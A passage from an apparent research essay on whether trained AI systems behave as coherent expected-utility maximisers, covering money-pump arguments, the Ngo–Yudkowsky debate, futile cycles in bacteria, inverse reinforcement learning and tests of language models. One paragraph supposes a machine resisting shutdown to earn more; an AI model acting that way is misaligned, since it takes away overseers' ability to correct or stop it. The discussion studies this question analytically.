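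The gap may not show within a single run. A machine that takes the album over the egg and a dollar, and later refuses to swap it for the egg alone, behaves exactly like a maximiser that likes the album best. Other critics replied that Thornley's agent needs foresight and a special rule to do what a maximiser does without them, and that it barely differs from a maximiser. Thornley agreed that an agent with a single gap might be very similar, but pointed out that an agent with many gaps can still avoid losses and might behave quite differently.

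### Whether avoiding every loss is worth the effort

The philosopher Adam Bales, also in 2023, rejected both premises as they stand. Against premise 1, he pointed out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent might dread some outcome so much that it will always pay a penny to avoid a risk of it, whether the risk is 10%, 0.1% or one in a trillion. This agent violates continuity, but it hasn't suffered a sure loss, since it gets a real reduction in risk for its penny. One could give up continuity and use a more general theory than expected utility, but that theory would rule out less behaviour.

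He argues against premise 2 that immunity to money pumps may not be worth the effort. Many company boards decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences are circular even though each member's are consistent. Such boards survive in highly competitive markets. To exploit a machine with circular preferences, someone would have to know those preferences and control the goods involved. It might be easier to lie to the machine or to know more than it does about the stock market. Developers could instead spend the effort of making the machine immune to money pumps on making it better at finance.

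The board example shows that incoherence can survive competition, but it is weaker evidence about machines because a board is harder to exploit. A board can refuse to reopen a decision, much as Thornley's agent refuses to go back for the egg, and few outsiders can choose the order of its votes. A machine that trades with millions of people would give them many more chances to find a circle in its preferences. Bales accepts a weaker conclusion, that training will push machines towards coherence, especially in situations that arise often and where exploitation is a serious risk. Although he doesn't pursue Thornley's objection, he suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences works if the aim is only to model behaviour.

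Bales adds the requirement, missing from the original argument, that knowing a machine maximises expected utility should help us predict what it will do. For the reason Shah gave, it doesn't help until someone restricts the utility function. Bales suggests looking for restrictions in how developers train current systems, or in the fact that simple functions are easier to compute with. How much the conclusion rules out then depends on the restriction a theorist adopts.

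| Reading of the conclusion | Behaviour it rules out |
|---|---|
| The machine maximises some function of whole histories | None |
| It maximises some function of the final state, possibly one that values all states equally | None |
| It cares only about a stated list of goods and money, and always prefers more money | Paying to end up with the same goods |
| It also has complete preferences over those goods | One copy taking the album over the egg and a dollar, while another takes the egg over the album |
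| Any incoherence is too subtle for people to find | A sure loss that someone described in advance |
| Training pushes it towards coherence | No single choice, but sure losses should become rarer as training improves |

None of these readings rules out a machine that lets people switch it off. A machine that prefers more money might resist shutdown if it expected to earn more by staying on, but one that values a quick shutdown above any sum of money would be just as coherent. To predict resistance, a theorist has to show that training is likely to produce goals that a shutdown would frustrate.

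## The dispute over whether expected utility theory has made advance predictions

The argument from sure losses starts with the losses a machine would suffer if it were incoherent. Most scientific theories instead get their support from predictions that came true. In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated in an online chat whether expected utility theory had any such successes. Ngo asked for something the theory had predicted before anyone knew the facts, and Yudkowsky thought that was the wrong thing to ask for.

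### What Ngo asked for and what Yudkowsky offered

Ngo thought expected utility could mislead people, as a powerful idea can when something it leaves out matters more. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design. Yudkowsky's early writing had stressed this process, but AI then advanced quickly because researchers trained networks with far more computing power. Yudkowsky replied that his argument had been about what would happen once AI was capable enough, and that it still held.

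He began by asking whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence. Evolution shaped human brains for life on the savanna, and the same brains got people to the Moon. In his view, choosing actions by their likely outcomes is such a simple pattern that it carries over to problems very different from the ones that produced it.

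Ngo repeated that he meant successful predictions. Yudkowsky said these were rare because people had already made the theory's deep predictions on shallower grounds. He compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. A critic may call this common sense, but if evolution had not shaped our desires, we might just as well have longed to roll down hills. Similarly, expected utility theory predicts that people want some things more than others, think some outcomes more likely than others, and prefer plans that are likely to get them what they want most. It also predicts that someone who wants money will look for a way around a new regulation that stops him from earning it.

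Yudkowsky did offer one prediction about the future. He said that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to put weights on features of outcomes and on the paths that might lead to them. It will then roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources between competing plans. For example, such a network might have to choose between a plan with a 10% chance of a result worth 100 and a plan with a 50% chance of a result worth 30. Multiplying gives 10 and 15, so it should choose the second, whereas a network that considered only the size of the result would choose the first. Yudkowsky qualified the prediction with "by default, usually, roughly", so a single contrary choice would not refute it. In 2021 this did not satisfy Ngo, who wanted a prediction that had already succeeded. Researchers have since begun testing language models for this pattern.

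Ngo expected a deep theory to yield insights in unexpected areas. He agreed that most of evolutionary theory's predictions are old, but said people have also derived new ones from it. Yudkowsky asked what new prediction the notion of probability had ever made. Ngo cited most applications of the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that he could then count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a new prediction, including algorithms for optimal stopping, the problem Simon's house seller faces. He thought this would be too easy, and he was right, because an algorithm that calculates the best acceptance price shows what a seller with certain goals and beliefs should do, but not what sellers or machines will do.

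### Known facts and new ones

A fact supports a theory to the extent that it is more probable if the theory is true than if it is false. The date on which people learned the fact has no direct bearing on this. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's laws allow, but general relativity still gained a lot of support by explaining the extra shift, because it gave the right amount without any adjustable parameters. So Yudkowsky is right that known facts can count as evidence, and asking what people would have wanted if evolution had not shaped them is the right kind of comparison.

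Ngo agreed that fitting known data is important evidence. But he worried that people who have already seen the data easily overestimate how well a theory fits them, and he thought advance predictions were the best protection against this. In later comments he gave another reason for wanting such predictions. He wasn't sure that expected utility theory was well enough defined to predict anything outside a few artificial settings. He said that being asked how the theory was wrong about AI felt like being asked how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, in which money also "flows". A successful new prediction would help show that the theory was more than a metaphor.

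Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was putting two kinds of idea in the same category. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, which astronomers used to find Neptune, whereas calculus is a tool that nobody would expect to predict the planets by itself. He thought Ngo should have asked how we know that a particular thing, such as an AI, closely resembles the abstraction.

This is a good distinction, but Yudkowsky still needs evidence that trained networks will roughly follow the formula for expected utility. The formula itself is mathematics and needs no evidence, but the claim about networks could be false. He accepted that he had little evidence, because we know of only two major examples of general optimisers, natural selection and humans, and we already know how both turned out. He said he lowered his confidence to match. He would call a perpetual motion machine impossible, but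 he allowed that AI might surprise him. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north but trusts the guess less than a map.

*Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* examines Yudkowsky's idea that deep knowledge narrows down the possible theories before any test. One participant in the discussion argues that Einstein must have ruled out millions of possible equations beforehand, since he found the right ones by checking only a couple of numbers. People may find good theories this way, but Einstein's equations still had to match those numbers.

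The known facts Yudkowsky cites are strong evidence against the view that people act at random or can only repeat what worked for their ancestors, but they hardly favour expected utility theory over its closest rivals. A satisficer whose income fell below her aspiration level would also look for a way round the regulation. President Kennedy's goal for the Moon programme was itself a threshold, to land a man there and bring him back safely before the end of the 1960s. The landing doesn't show that anyone multiplied values by probabilities. Yudkowsky could reply that his fears about AI don't depend on exact multiplication, since a machine that competently pursued a threshold could be dangerous too. That seems right, but then his evidence supports a weaker claim, that capable agents plan towards goals.

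### Wentworth's prediction about cells

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth offered an example that he hadn't checked against any data. Bacteria can often turn one chemical into another and back, because their surroundings sometimes contain more of one and sometimes more of the other. Doing both at once wastes energy. Wentworth predicted that at any time we can assign a value to every chemical in the cell, including those that carry energy, such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. He made an exception for reactions that happen without an enzyme, since a cell has few ways to stop them.

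Suppose a cell turns A into B using ATP, the main energy carrier in cells. When ATP gives up its energy, it leaves behind ADP and phosphate. The two reactions are

A + ATP → B + ADP

B + water → A + phosphate.

Let a, b, c, d and p be the values of A, B, ATP, ADP and phosphate, and let water be worth nothing. If the cell runs both reactions, neither may lose value:

b + d ≥ a + c

a + p ≥ b.

Adding these inequalities cancels a and b and leaves d + p ≥ c. ADP and phosphate, the spent form of ATP, must therefore together be worth at least as much as ATP. If we assume ATP is worth more, the two reactions contradict the theory. For example, if A is worth 10, ATP 3, ADP 1 and phosphate 0, the first inequality requires B to be worth at least 12, and the second requires it to be worth at most 10.

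Without the assumption about ATP, there is no contradiction. We could value every chemical at zero, and every reaction would pass the test, just as every choice passes when an agent is indifferent among all the options. The ATP assumption rules this out, just as assuming that a shopper always wants more rules out total indifference. It is usually easy to defend, because cells need ATP for so many other things.

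The cancellation works for cycles of any length, though long ones are much harder to spot. *Constraint-Based Model of Shewanella oneidensis MR-1 Metabolism* describes a computer search for ATP-burning cycles in a model of one bacterium. The 130 smallest cycles had two to 11 reactions each. A biologist who measured the rates of all these reactions could check whether any set of values fits those rates.

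Wentworth's condition still allows a good deal of inefficiency. *E. coli* often turns glucose into acetate and excretes it, although burning the glucose completely would yield more ATP. This isn't a cycle, and it produces some ATP, so we can easily find values that fit this behavior.

Liebermeister (2014) had already published a stricter version of the idea in *Enzyme economy in metabolic networks*, which assumes that cells have the best possible amount of each enzyme. Making enzymes uses resources, so each active enzyme must provide enough benefit to make up for them. Unless a reaction is useful in some other way, its products must therefore be worth strictly more than its ingredients. Liebermeister proved that, once the cell's objective has fixed the values of what the cell takes in and produces, such values exist exactly when its reactions contain no wasteful cycle. This resembles Afriat's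 theorem about shoppers. In Liebermeister's version, a theorist can no longer value everything at zero, and could allow the cycle only by valuing the spent form of ATP above ATP itself.

*Metabolic fluxes and value production* (2014) points out that modellers can systematically find and remove such cycles. A model with the cycles removed is not evidence that real cells avoid them, because the modeller has assumed that they do.

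Wentworth noted that his prediction uses only utility, since nothing in it is uncertain. He sketched another prediction for expected utility, about reserves such as fat. A reserve should be worth the average of its values in the environments the organism might meet, weighted by the probability of each environment, and these probabilities should be the same for every reserve. Suppose fat is worth 8 in a famine and nothing in times of plenty, and an animal treats it as worth 2. That implies a 25% chance of famine. Another reserve, worth 6 in a famine and 2 in times of plenty, should then be worth 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3. If the animal treated it as worth 5, that would contradict the theory. To test this, biologists would have to measure separately what each reserve is worth in each environment, because otherwise they could choose values that fit.

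Ngo called Wentworth's example very useful and wanted more like it. But the example is about what natural selection does to cells, so it supports claims about trained networks only to the extent that training resembles natural selection.

### What bacteria do

Biologists call these loops futile cycles, and the best-known one behaves roughly as Wentworth predicted. *E. coli* uses ATP to add a phosphate to fructose-6-phosphate when it breaks down sugar, and removes that phosphate when it makes sugar. According to *Escherichia coli metabolism under short-term repetitive substrate dynamics*, the cell usually regulates this cycle tightly and loses little energy to it. But biologists already knew this, and Wentworth called the two-reaction case obvious, so it illustrates Yudkowsky's point that someone has usually made the theory's predictions before. The less obvious claim that one set of values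 fits the whole network would be a better test.

Another cycle involves ammonium, which *E. coli* needs for growth. When ammonium is scarce, the cell uses energy to pump it in, because the enzyme that uses ammonium binds it weakly and so needs a high concentration inside the cell. Some of the ammonium turns into ammonia and leaks out through the membrane, and the cell has to pump it in again. *Ranking network mechanisms by how they fit diverse experiments* reports simulations in which GlnK, a protein that can block the pump, is essential for limiting this waste. Maeda, Kurata and colleagues (2026), in *Computer experimentation reveals mechanisms for signaling and coupled transport*, found that the cell's regulation keeps the cycle small while allowing fast growth, although the energy loss is still substantial when ammonium is scarce. This doesn't contradict Wentworth, because the leak happens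 without an enzyme.

Other cycles are harder to reconcile with his prediction. *Escherichia coli metabolism under short-term repetitive substrate dynamics* cites a study in which a cycle between oxaloacetate and phosphoenolpyruvate used 8.2% of the ATP that *E. coli* produced when growing very slowly. The share rose as growth slowed. *Controlled burn* (Jakowec and Finkel, 2025) describes one bacterium that ran the fructose cycle while short of nutrients, and another, from the stomachs of cattle, that simultaneously stored and broke down the same carbohydrate when it wasn't growing.

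Jakowec and Finkel review several purposes that such cycles might serve. The heat may speed up growth or help fight off viruses. A cycle can also make a cell more responsive. For example, if a reaction runs at a rate of 100 and its reverse at 98, the net rate is 2. Speeding up the forward reaction by 2% doubles the net rate, whereas without the cycle it would rise by only 2%. Keeping enzymes for both directions may also help a cell switch foods quickly. In simulations of *E. coli*, cells with more of both kinds of enzyme before a change of food had more futile cycling but resumed growth sooner.

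They also suggest that bacteria in supposedly starved laboratory cultures may have plenty of energy. If so, the assumption that ATP is worth more than its spent form could be false in these experiments. Researchers could check this by giving the bacteria more energy. If the bacteria then grew faster, ATP was valuable to them, and the cycle would still need an explanation.

### Whether a missing purpose would count against the theory

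Wentworth had said that if his prediction failed, biologists had probably found an organism using resources for something useful that nobody had noticed. Another participant objected that this seemed to protect the theory from any result. Wentworth replied that this explanation was a further prediction, and that it would count heavily against the theory if biologists investigated the exception and found no such use.

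A third participant compared this to thermodynamics. An engine can turn at most 1 − T₁/T₂ of its heat into work, where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of its cold and hot sides in kelvin. For an engine running between 300 and 600 kelvin, the limit is 50%. If an inventor's engine seemed to reach 60%, physicists would look for a hidden source of energy before they doubted thermodynamics.

They would have good reasons, because the limit comes from the second law of thermodynamics, by which entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, tends to rise. Another participant traced this law to the very low entropy with which the universe began, so doubting it would mean doubting much else in physics. Physicists can also finish the search for a hidden source by putting the engine in a sealed box, running it for a long time and measuring all the heat and work that cross the walls. A hidden battery would have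 to supply at least 10 joules for every 100 joules of heat the engine takes in, so more energy would come out than went in until the battery ran down. If the engine instead kept turning 60 of every 100 joules into work and passing the other 40 to the cold side as heat, the inventor would have found a real exception.

Biologists can't add up usefulness the way physicists add up energy, and they can't list everything that might help a bacterium somewhere. If they rule out heat, responsiveness and quick switching between foods as purposes, a defender can always suggest another. So Wentworth's reply works only if someone says beforehand which purposes to look for and what result would rule each one out. For example, if the cycle that burned 8.2% of the ATP exists to help bacteria switch foods quickly, bacteria without it should take longer to switch. In conditions like those in which they evolved,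 this delay should also harm them more than the saved ATP helps them.

Jakowec and Finkel studied a cycle in *E. coli* that shows how hard it can be to settle such a question. When the bacterium stops growing, it makes a sugar called trehalose, moves it out through its inner membrane, splits it into glucose and takes the glucose back in. They think the returning glucose helps the cell adjust to its own carbon supply. But when they removed the gene for the enzyme that splits trehalose, the mutants had more ATP and outcompeted normal cells. This counts against the idea that the cycle is useful, unless the mutants do worse in some other situation.

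*Synergistic interactions between glycogen and trehalose mediate adaptation to the stationary phase* describes a related mutant that did have such a weakness. The mutant, which lacked genes for making trehalose and another stored carbohydrate, outcompeted normal cells early on but was more sensitive to stress. However, trehalose itself protects cells from stress, so the weakness may have nothing to do with the cycle. A better test would be to expose the mutant that makes trehalose but can't split it to the same stresses.

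A cycle might also have no purpose because the bacterium is in an unfamiliar environment. *Constraint-Based Model of Shewanella oneidensis MR-1 Metabolism* suggests this for a species that rarely meets high levels of oxygen in nature and may waste energy when it does. A defender could use this explanation for almost any laboratory result, but it also implies that if biologists grew the bacteria in oxygen for thousands of generations, mutants that wasted less energy should take over. If such mutants appeared and failed to spread, and none of the purposes named beforehand explained why, Wentworth's prediction would have failed.

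## Whether goals and limits can be told apart from behaviour

Inferring both an agent's goals and its limits from its behaviour is much harder than inferring one when the other is known. If a chess player gives away her queen, she may be a poor player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. An observer could work out which if they already knew either how well she played or what she wanted. Biologists face the same difficulty when a cell seems to waste energy, since it may be making a mistake or doing something useful that nobody has noticed.

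In inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to infer an agent's goals from its actions. They usually represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number of points to each action in each situation. To get from a goal to a policy, they also have to specify how the agent plans, including its limits and mistakes.

### Why any goal fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call any rule that turns goals into policies a planner. A planner p and a goal R explain a policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every goal R, some planner p explains π together with R. This is true because p can be the planner that produces π whatever goal it receives.

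Suppose the chess player reaches ten endgames that she could win. She finds the winning move in the six that require looking no more than three moves ahead, and misses it in the other four. At least five combinations of goal and planner fit her moves.

| Her goal | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To win | Looks three moves ahead and picks the move that seems best |
| To lose | Looks three moves ahead and picks the move that seems best for the opposite goal |
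| None | Makes these ten moves whatever her goal is |
| One point for each of these ten moves | Picks the move that earns the most points at once |
| Minus one point for each of these ten moves | Picks the move that earns the fewest points at once |

Most people would accept the first pair. The second reverses both the goal and the planner, and the two reversals cancel out. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate, because in each one either the goal or the planner contributes nothing to explaining the behaviour. The fourth rewards the agent for whatever it does, like the utility function that gives a twitching robot a point for every twitch.

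The table leaves out a good player who wants to lose, because she would have lost the six easy endgames too. So more evidence can rule out particular pairs. In an eleventh endgame that requires looking two moves ahead, the first two pairs predict that the player will win, while the last three predict nothing until someone adds another move to the list. But the first two make the same prediction in every possible position, so no record of her games could show which is correct.

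Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so all five pairs predict her moves equally well. The choice between them still matters for helping her. A computer that took over in a hard endgame should win it if the first pair is correct and lose it if the second is. A helper's regret is how far its result falls short of the best possible one. Whatever the helper does, its regret under some goal that fits her behaviour is at least half the largest regret any helper could have.

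### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Armstrong and Mindermann test the objection that the degenerate pairs are contrived and that an observer should prefer the simplest explanation. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

The simplest pair of planner and goal that fits the agent's behaviour is the one with the shortest program. Applying its planner to its goal gives the agent's policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into a planner that follows it whatever the goal, or into a goal that gives one point for following it. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair. Reversing the goal and the planner takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

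They also argue that the pair most people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to contain facts about human error that the policy alone doesn't provide, such as how much of a high bid for a box of chocolates comes from anchoring and how much from liking chocolate. They support this conjecture with examples but don't prove it. Their main argument doesn't depend on it, because even if the accepted pair were as simple as any other, its reverse would be just as simple.

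These results assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the accepted pair is the single symbol 0, but they would have to know that pair already. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help much, and neither does requiring the goal and the planner to be about equally complex. This requirement excludes the three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still meet it by using one of them for half of all situations and another for the rest.

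### Assumptions about planning, other tasks and internal evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about goals or planning that he can't learn from behaviour alone, which they call normative assumptions. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone wanted and where she went wrong. But Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and in one study some participants changed their minds about which choice in a gamble was rational.

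Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often assume that agents choose well but with noise. If Q(a) is the long-run value of action a, the agent takes it with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. A player who makes one move twice as often as another move must then value it more, by ln 2/β. Fixing the planner in this way rules out the reversed pair, because a player who wanted to lose would usually make losing moves.

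Some ambiguity remains even then. Frequencies reveal only differences in value, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone don't determine an agent's goal, its beliefs and how much it discounts the future. An observer who knows the goal can learn more about the beliefs. In tennis, for instance, he can assume that the server values winning the game at one and losing it at zero. If he instead knows the beliefs and the discounting, he can infer the goal up to what *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls a state-dependent potential. This means he can't detect a bonus for entering a situation if the agent loses the same amount on leaving, plus enough to offset the discounting.

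Observing the agent in several tasks can reduce this remaining ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof of this for agents with a similar kind of noise. But more tasks don't solve the original problem if the planner is unknown, because the reversed pair fits the behaviour in every task.

Tasks with a known goal are more useful. An experimenter could pay the chess player for every win, study her mistakes, and then assume that she makes similar mistakes when nobody is paying her. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the goal in separate steps, but according to Skalse and Abate they ran into significant practical difficulties. The method also rests on the normative assumptions that she wants the money and that she plans the same way without it.

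A third source of evidence is what happens inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and only a hand with the other two tens could beat her. Such a hand is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and has judged Bob's hand by the odds. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants him to win, and has judged his hand by his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code and see whether it calls when its estimated chance of winning is above 50% or below. But the observer would have to be sure that the number labelled "chance of winning" really was that, and human brains have no such labels.

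This kind of evidence may be particularly important for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually guess an animal's drives, but are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to move through a grid to a goal square. When they added a key that served no purpose, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suspect the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. An observer could call this a distraction, which is a limit, or a liking for keys, which is a goal.

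They then examined the model's wrong moves in grids without a key. They trained a small network to decode, from the model's internal activity, a map of where the model took the walls, the goal and itself to be. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal with mistaken beliefs. Some of this agreement could be chance, since on an open grid a map with the goal in a random square would make any given move right nearly half the time. In fairly open grids the share was above 80%, well above chance, but in mazes it was only 37%. Altering the activity at single points like those used to decode the map didn't change the model's moves, so they haven't shown that the model uses this map to choose its moves.

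### When the assumed limits are slightly wrong

Any assumption about how people plan will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how much such errors affect the inferred goal. They score the distance between two goals from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means the goals rank all policies in the same order, 1 means they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 means the goals are more or less unrelated.

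*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that an observer can misjudge how noisy an agent's choices are and still correctly infer how the agent ranks its options. If the observer assumes half the true β, he will think the differences in value between options are twice as large as they are, but the order won't change.

Errors about discounting can be much worse. Suppose a woman can take €10 now or wait a year for €12. She values a euro next year at 90 cents now, so waiting is worth €10.80 to her and she waits. An observer assumes that she values next year's euro at 95 cents. He considers two goals that could explain her choice:

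| | Effect of waiting now | Effect next year | Value at 95 cents | Value at 90 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cares only about the money | 0 | +12 | 11.40 | 10.80 |
| She hates waiting but loves having waited | −19 | +32 | 11.40 | 9.80 |

At a rate of 95 cents, the two goals give waiting the same value, so the observer can't tell them apart. At her true rate, they lead to different choices, because someone with the second goal would take the €10. If the observer had assumed her true rate, confusing two goals that gave waiting the same value would have done no harm here.

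A much smaller error can have the same effect if the two amounts are larger. If he assumes 90.1 cents, a loss of €901 now followed by a gain of €1,012 also seems better than taking the €10, but at her true rate it is again worth only €9.80. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, can lead to an inferred goal about as far from the true one as an unrelated goal.

Small errors in measuring behaviour can also mislead. A chess player who slightly prefers winning and one who slightly prefers losing both play almost at random, so someone who sees only a limited sample of their games could easily confuse the two. Excluding goals with small numbers doesn't solve this, because a weak preference can be combined with large amounts that cancel out, like the €901 and the €1,012.

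These theorems describe the worst case, so a single strange goal is enough to make an assumption fail. Few people would dislike waiting as much as losing €901 and then enjoy having waited even more than they disliked it. An observer who rules out such goals in advance may do much better, as long as the true goal isn't one of them. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong assumptions about planning led to large errors in the inferred goal, but better assumptions reduced those errors.

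### Predicting choices in new situations

Two goals that lead to the same behaviour in one place can lead to opposite behaviour in another. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a robot on a slippery floor that tries to step right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal chances. Under one goal, it gets a point for any of these moves. Under another, it loses a point for moving straight right but gets two points for each diagonal move, which also averages one point. Under each goal, the corresponding moves to the left have the opposite scores, so the robot goes right in both cases. On a dry floor, where it always moves straight, it would go right under the first goal and left under the second.

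Knowing the goal doesn't remove this kind of uncertainty, because the agent's beliefs about the new situation may still be unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can predict in that case. It assumes that the AI maximises a known utility between 0 and 1 and has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in its training environment. When the environment changes, the observer considers every model of the world consistent with the AI's behaviour so far and works out what the AI would do under each.

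The AI is weakly predictable if at least one decision is not the best under any of these models, so the observer can rule it out. It is strongly predictable if the same single decision is best under all of them, so the observer can rule out every other decision. With only two options, ruling out one means predicting the other, so the two notions are equivalent.

Their first theorem covers changes that set some feature Z to a fixed value z. Let c be what the AI observes before deciding. For each decision d, let q(d) be the share of training cases in which Z was z and the AI observed c, let y(d) be the average utility in those cases, and let m(d) be the share of cases in which Z had some other value. The AI is weakly predictable if and only if there are two decisions, d and e, such that

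y(d)q(d) / [q(d) + m(d)] − [y(e)q(e) + m(e)] / [q(e) + m(e)] > 0.

The observer can then rule out e. Forcing Z to be z changes nothing in cases where Z was already z, so the AI knows what will happen in those cases. It has never seen what happens in the other cases when Z is forced to be z, so it might believe anything about them. The first fraction is calculated as if these other cases all turn out as badly as possible under d, and the second as if they all turn out as well as possible under e. If d is still better, the AI must prefer it.

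Bellot and colleagues apply this to a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, to make as many patients as possible recover. It learned from patients of whom 40% had normal blood pressure. Doctors now want to use it for people who take a second drug that makes everyone's blood pressure normal. The AI has no other information about a patient, so the condition for ruling out A simplifies to

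P(normal pressure and recovery on B) + P(normal pressure and no recovery on A) − 1 > 0.

In the training data, the first probability is 0.4 and the second is 0.2, which gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. To test whether the observer can rule out B, we swap the treatments. The share of patients with normal pressure who recovered on A is 0.2, and the share with normal pressure who failed to recover on B is 0, which gives 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. Both results are negative, so he can't rule out either treatment. As far as he can tell, the AI may believe that B's recovery rate is anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than A's to 80 points higher.

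Two possible models of the world show why. Each divides patients into five equally common types that nobody can observe directly.

| Type | Normal pressure without the drug | Recovers in training on | Recovers with the drug, model 1 | Recovers with the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | B | B | B |
| 2 | No | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | No | A | B | A |
| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
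| 5 | No | Neither | B | A |
| Recovery on A | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Recovery on B | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit the training data perfectly, and they agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure the drug doesn't change. An AI using the first model would choose B for people on the drug, and one using the second would choose A.

The AI is more predictable when the new situation resembles the old one. Suppose 90% of the training patients had normal blood pressure, and that 80% of all patients had normal pressure and recovered on B, while 20% had normal pressure and recovered on A. Then 70% had normal pressure and didn't recover on A. The condition gives 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, so the observer can rule out A. Training in several environments can help for the same reason. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, the observer can never rule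 out any decision.

These bounds allow for every conceivable model, including very odd ones. The −0.4 and −0.8 therefore mean that the observer has no guarantee, but someone who knew more about how such systems learn might still make a good guess.

### Agents that ignore small differences

Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that maximises only approximately. It reliably avoids a decision only if another is better by more than a threshold λ. The condition is the same, except that the left-hand side must be greater than λ instead of 0.

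Suppose the observer has shown that the best treatment beats three others by at least 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. If λ is 0, he can rule out all three and predict the AI's choice exactly. He can rule out two if λ is 0.1, one if it is 0.3, and none if it is 0.6. The left-hand side cannot exceed 1, so an AI with a λ of 1 could do anything. A theorist therefore has to fix λ beforehand, like any other limit.

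Uncertainty about the AI's goal also weakens the predictions. Suppose the medical AI has learned its own notion of recovery, and the observer knows only that it counts at least 90% of the patients he regards as recovered. The two bounds then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. He can never rule out a treatment from this assumption alone, because the AI might also count all the patients he regards as failures as successes. In the example where he could rule out A, he could still do so if he also knew that the AI counted at most 10% of the failures as successes, which would make the bound 0.35.

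### Inferring how far someone looks ahead

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, showed that a limit inferred from behaviour can sometimes improve predictions. In their model, an agent searches for a good action but stops after a certain amount of computation, called its inference budget. They estimate the budget from some of the agent's choices and use it to predict others.

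This differs from assuming that agents choose well but with noise. Suppose someone prefers an orange star to a blue one, but takes the blue one when finding the orange one requires a long search. The usual noisy model can't explain why they take the orange star when it is easy to find and the blue one when it isn't, because its predictions depend only on what each option is worth, but a budget can.

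They first simulated agents in mazes with five exits. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the researchers inferred both these depths and the value of each exit. Their method predicted 44% of new moves correctly, compared with 20% for the noisy model. The method recovered the depths almost perfectly, so most of its wrong predictions probably came from errors in the estimated exit values. But this was an easy test, because the simulated agents planned exactly as the method assumed.

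The gains were much smaller with real people. In chess, the method predicted 44.17% of moves when the researchers grouped players by rating. A rival model that estimated how far players trusted their calculations over their first instincts predicted 43.77%, and a model without search predicted 42.06%. In a game where one person describes a colour and another picks it out, the inferred budgets made almost no difference when the researchers grouped pairs of players by skill (84.0% against 83.9% for the noisy model). When the researchers grouped rounds by difficulty, the budgets made the predictions slightly worse (82.7% against 83.5%).

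The chess budgets were larger for stronger players, for people facing stronger opponents, and in games that allowed more time per move. The method did not require this pattern, so the budgets probably reflect how much people calculate.

Jacob and colleagues could estimate these limits because they assumed that everyone was trying to win. Their results give some support to that assumption. If bad moves came mostly from good players trying to lose, extra time should have helped them find worse moves, and there would be no obvious reason for the estimated budgets to grow with the time available. But the results can't rule out that a player wants to lose and always plans for the opposite, because that would produce exactly the same moves.

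## What tests of language models show

A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Companies then train most of them further to act as assistants. Language models are in some ways easier to test than chess players, because an experimenter can ask one model thousands of questions and start each from a blank memory. Andrews proposes using this ease of testing to turn the theorems of decision theory into routine tests. These tests need no correct answers or human ratings, because they only compare a model's answers with one another. The theorems also hold in both directions, so a model that passes has answered exactly as an agent with some goal would, and no further test of the same kind of rationality could fault the same answers.

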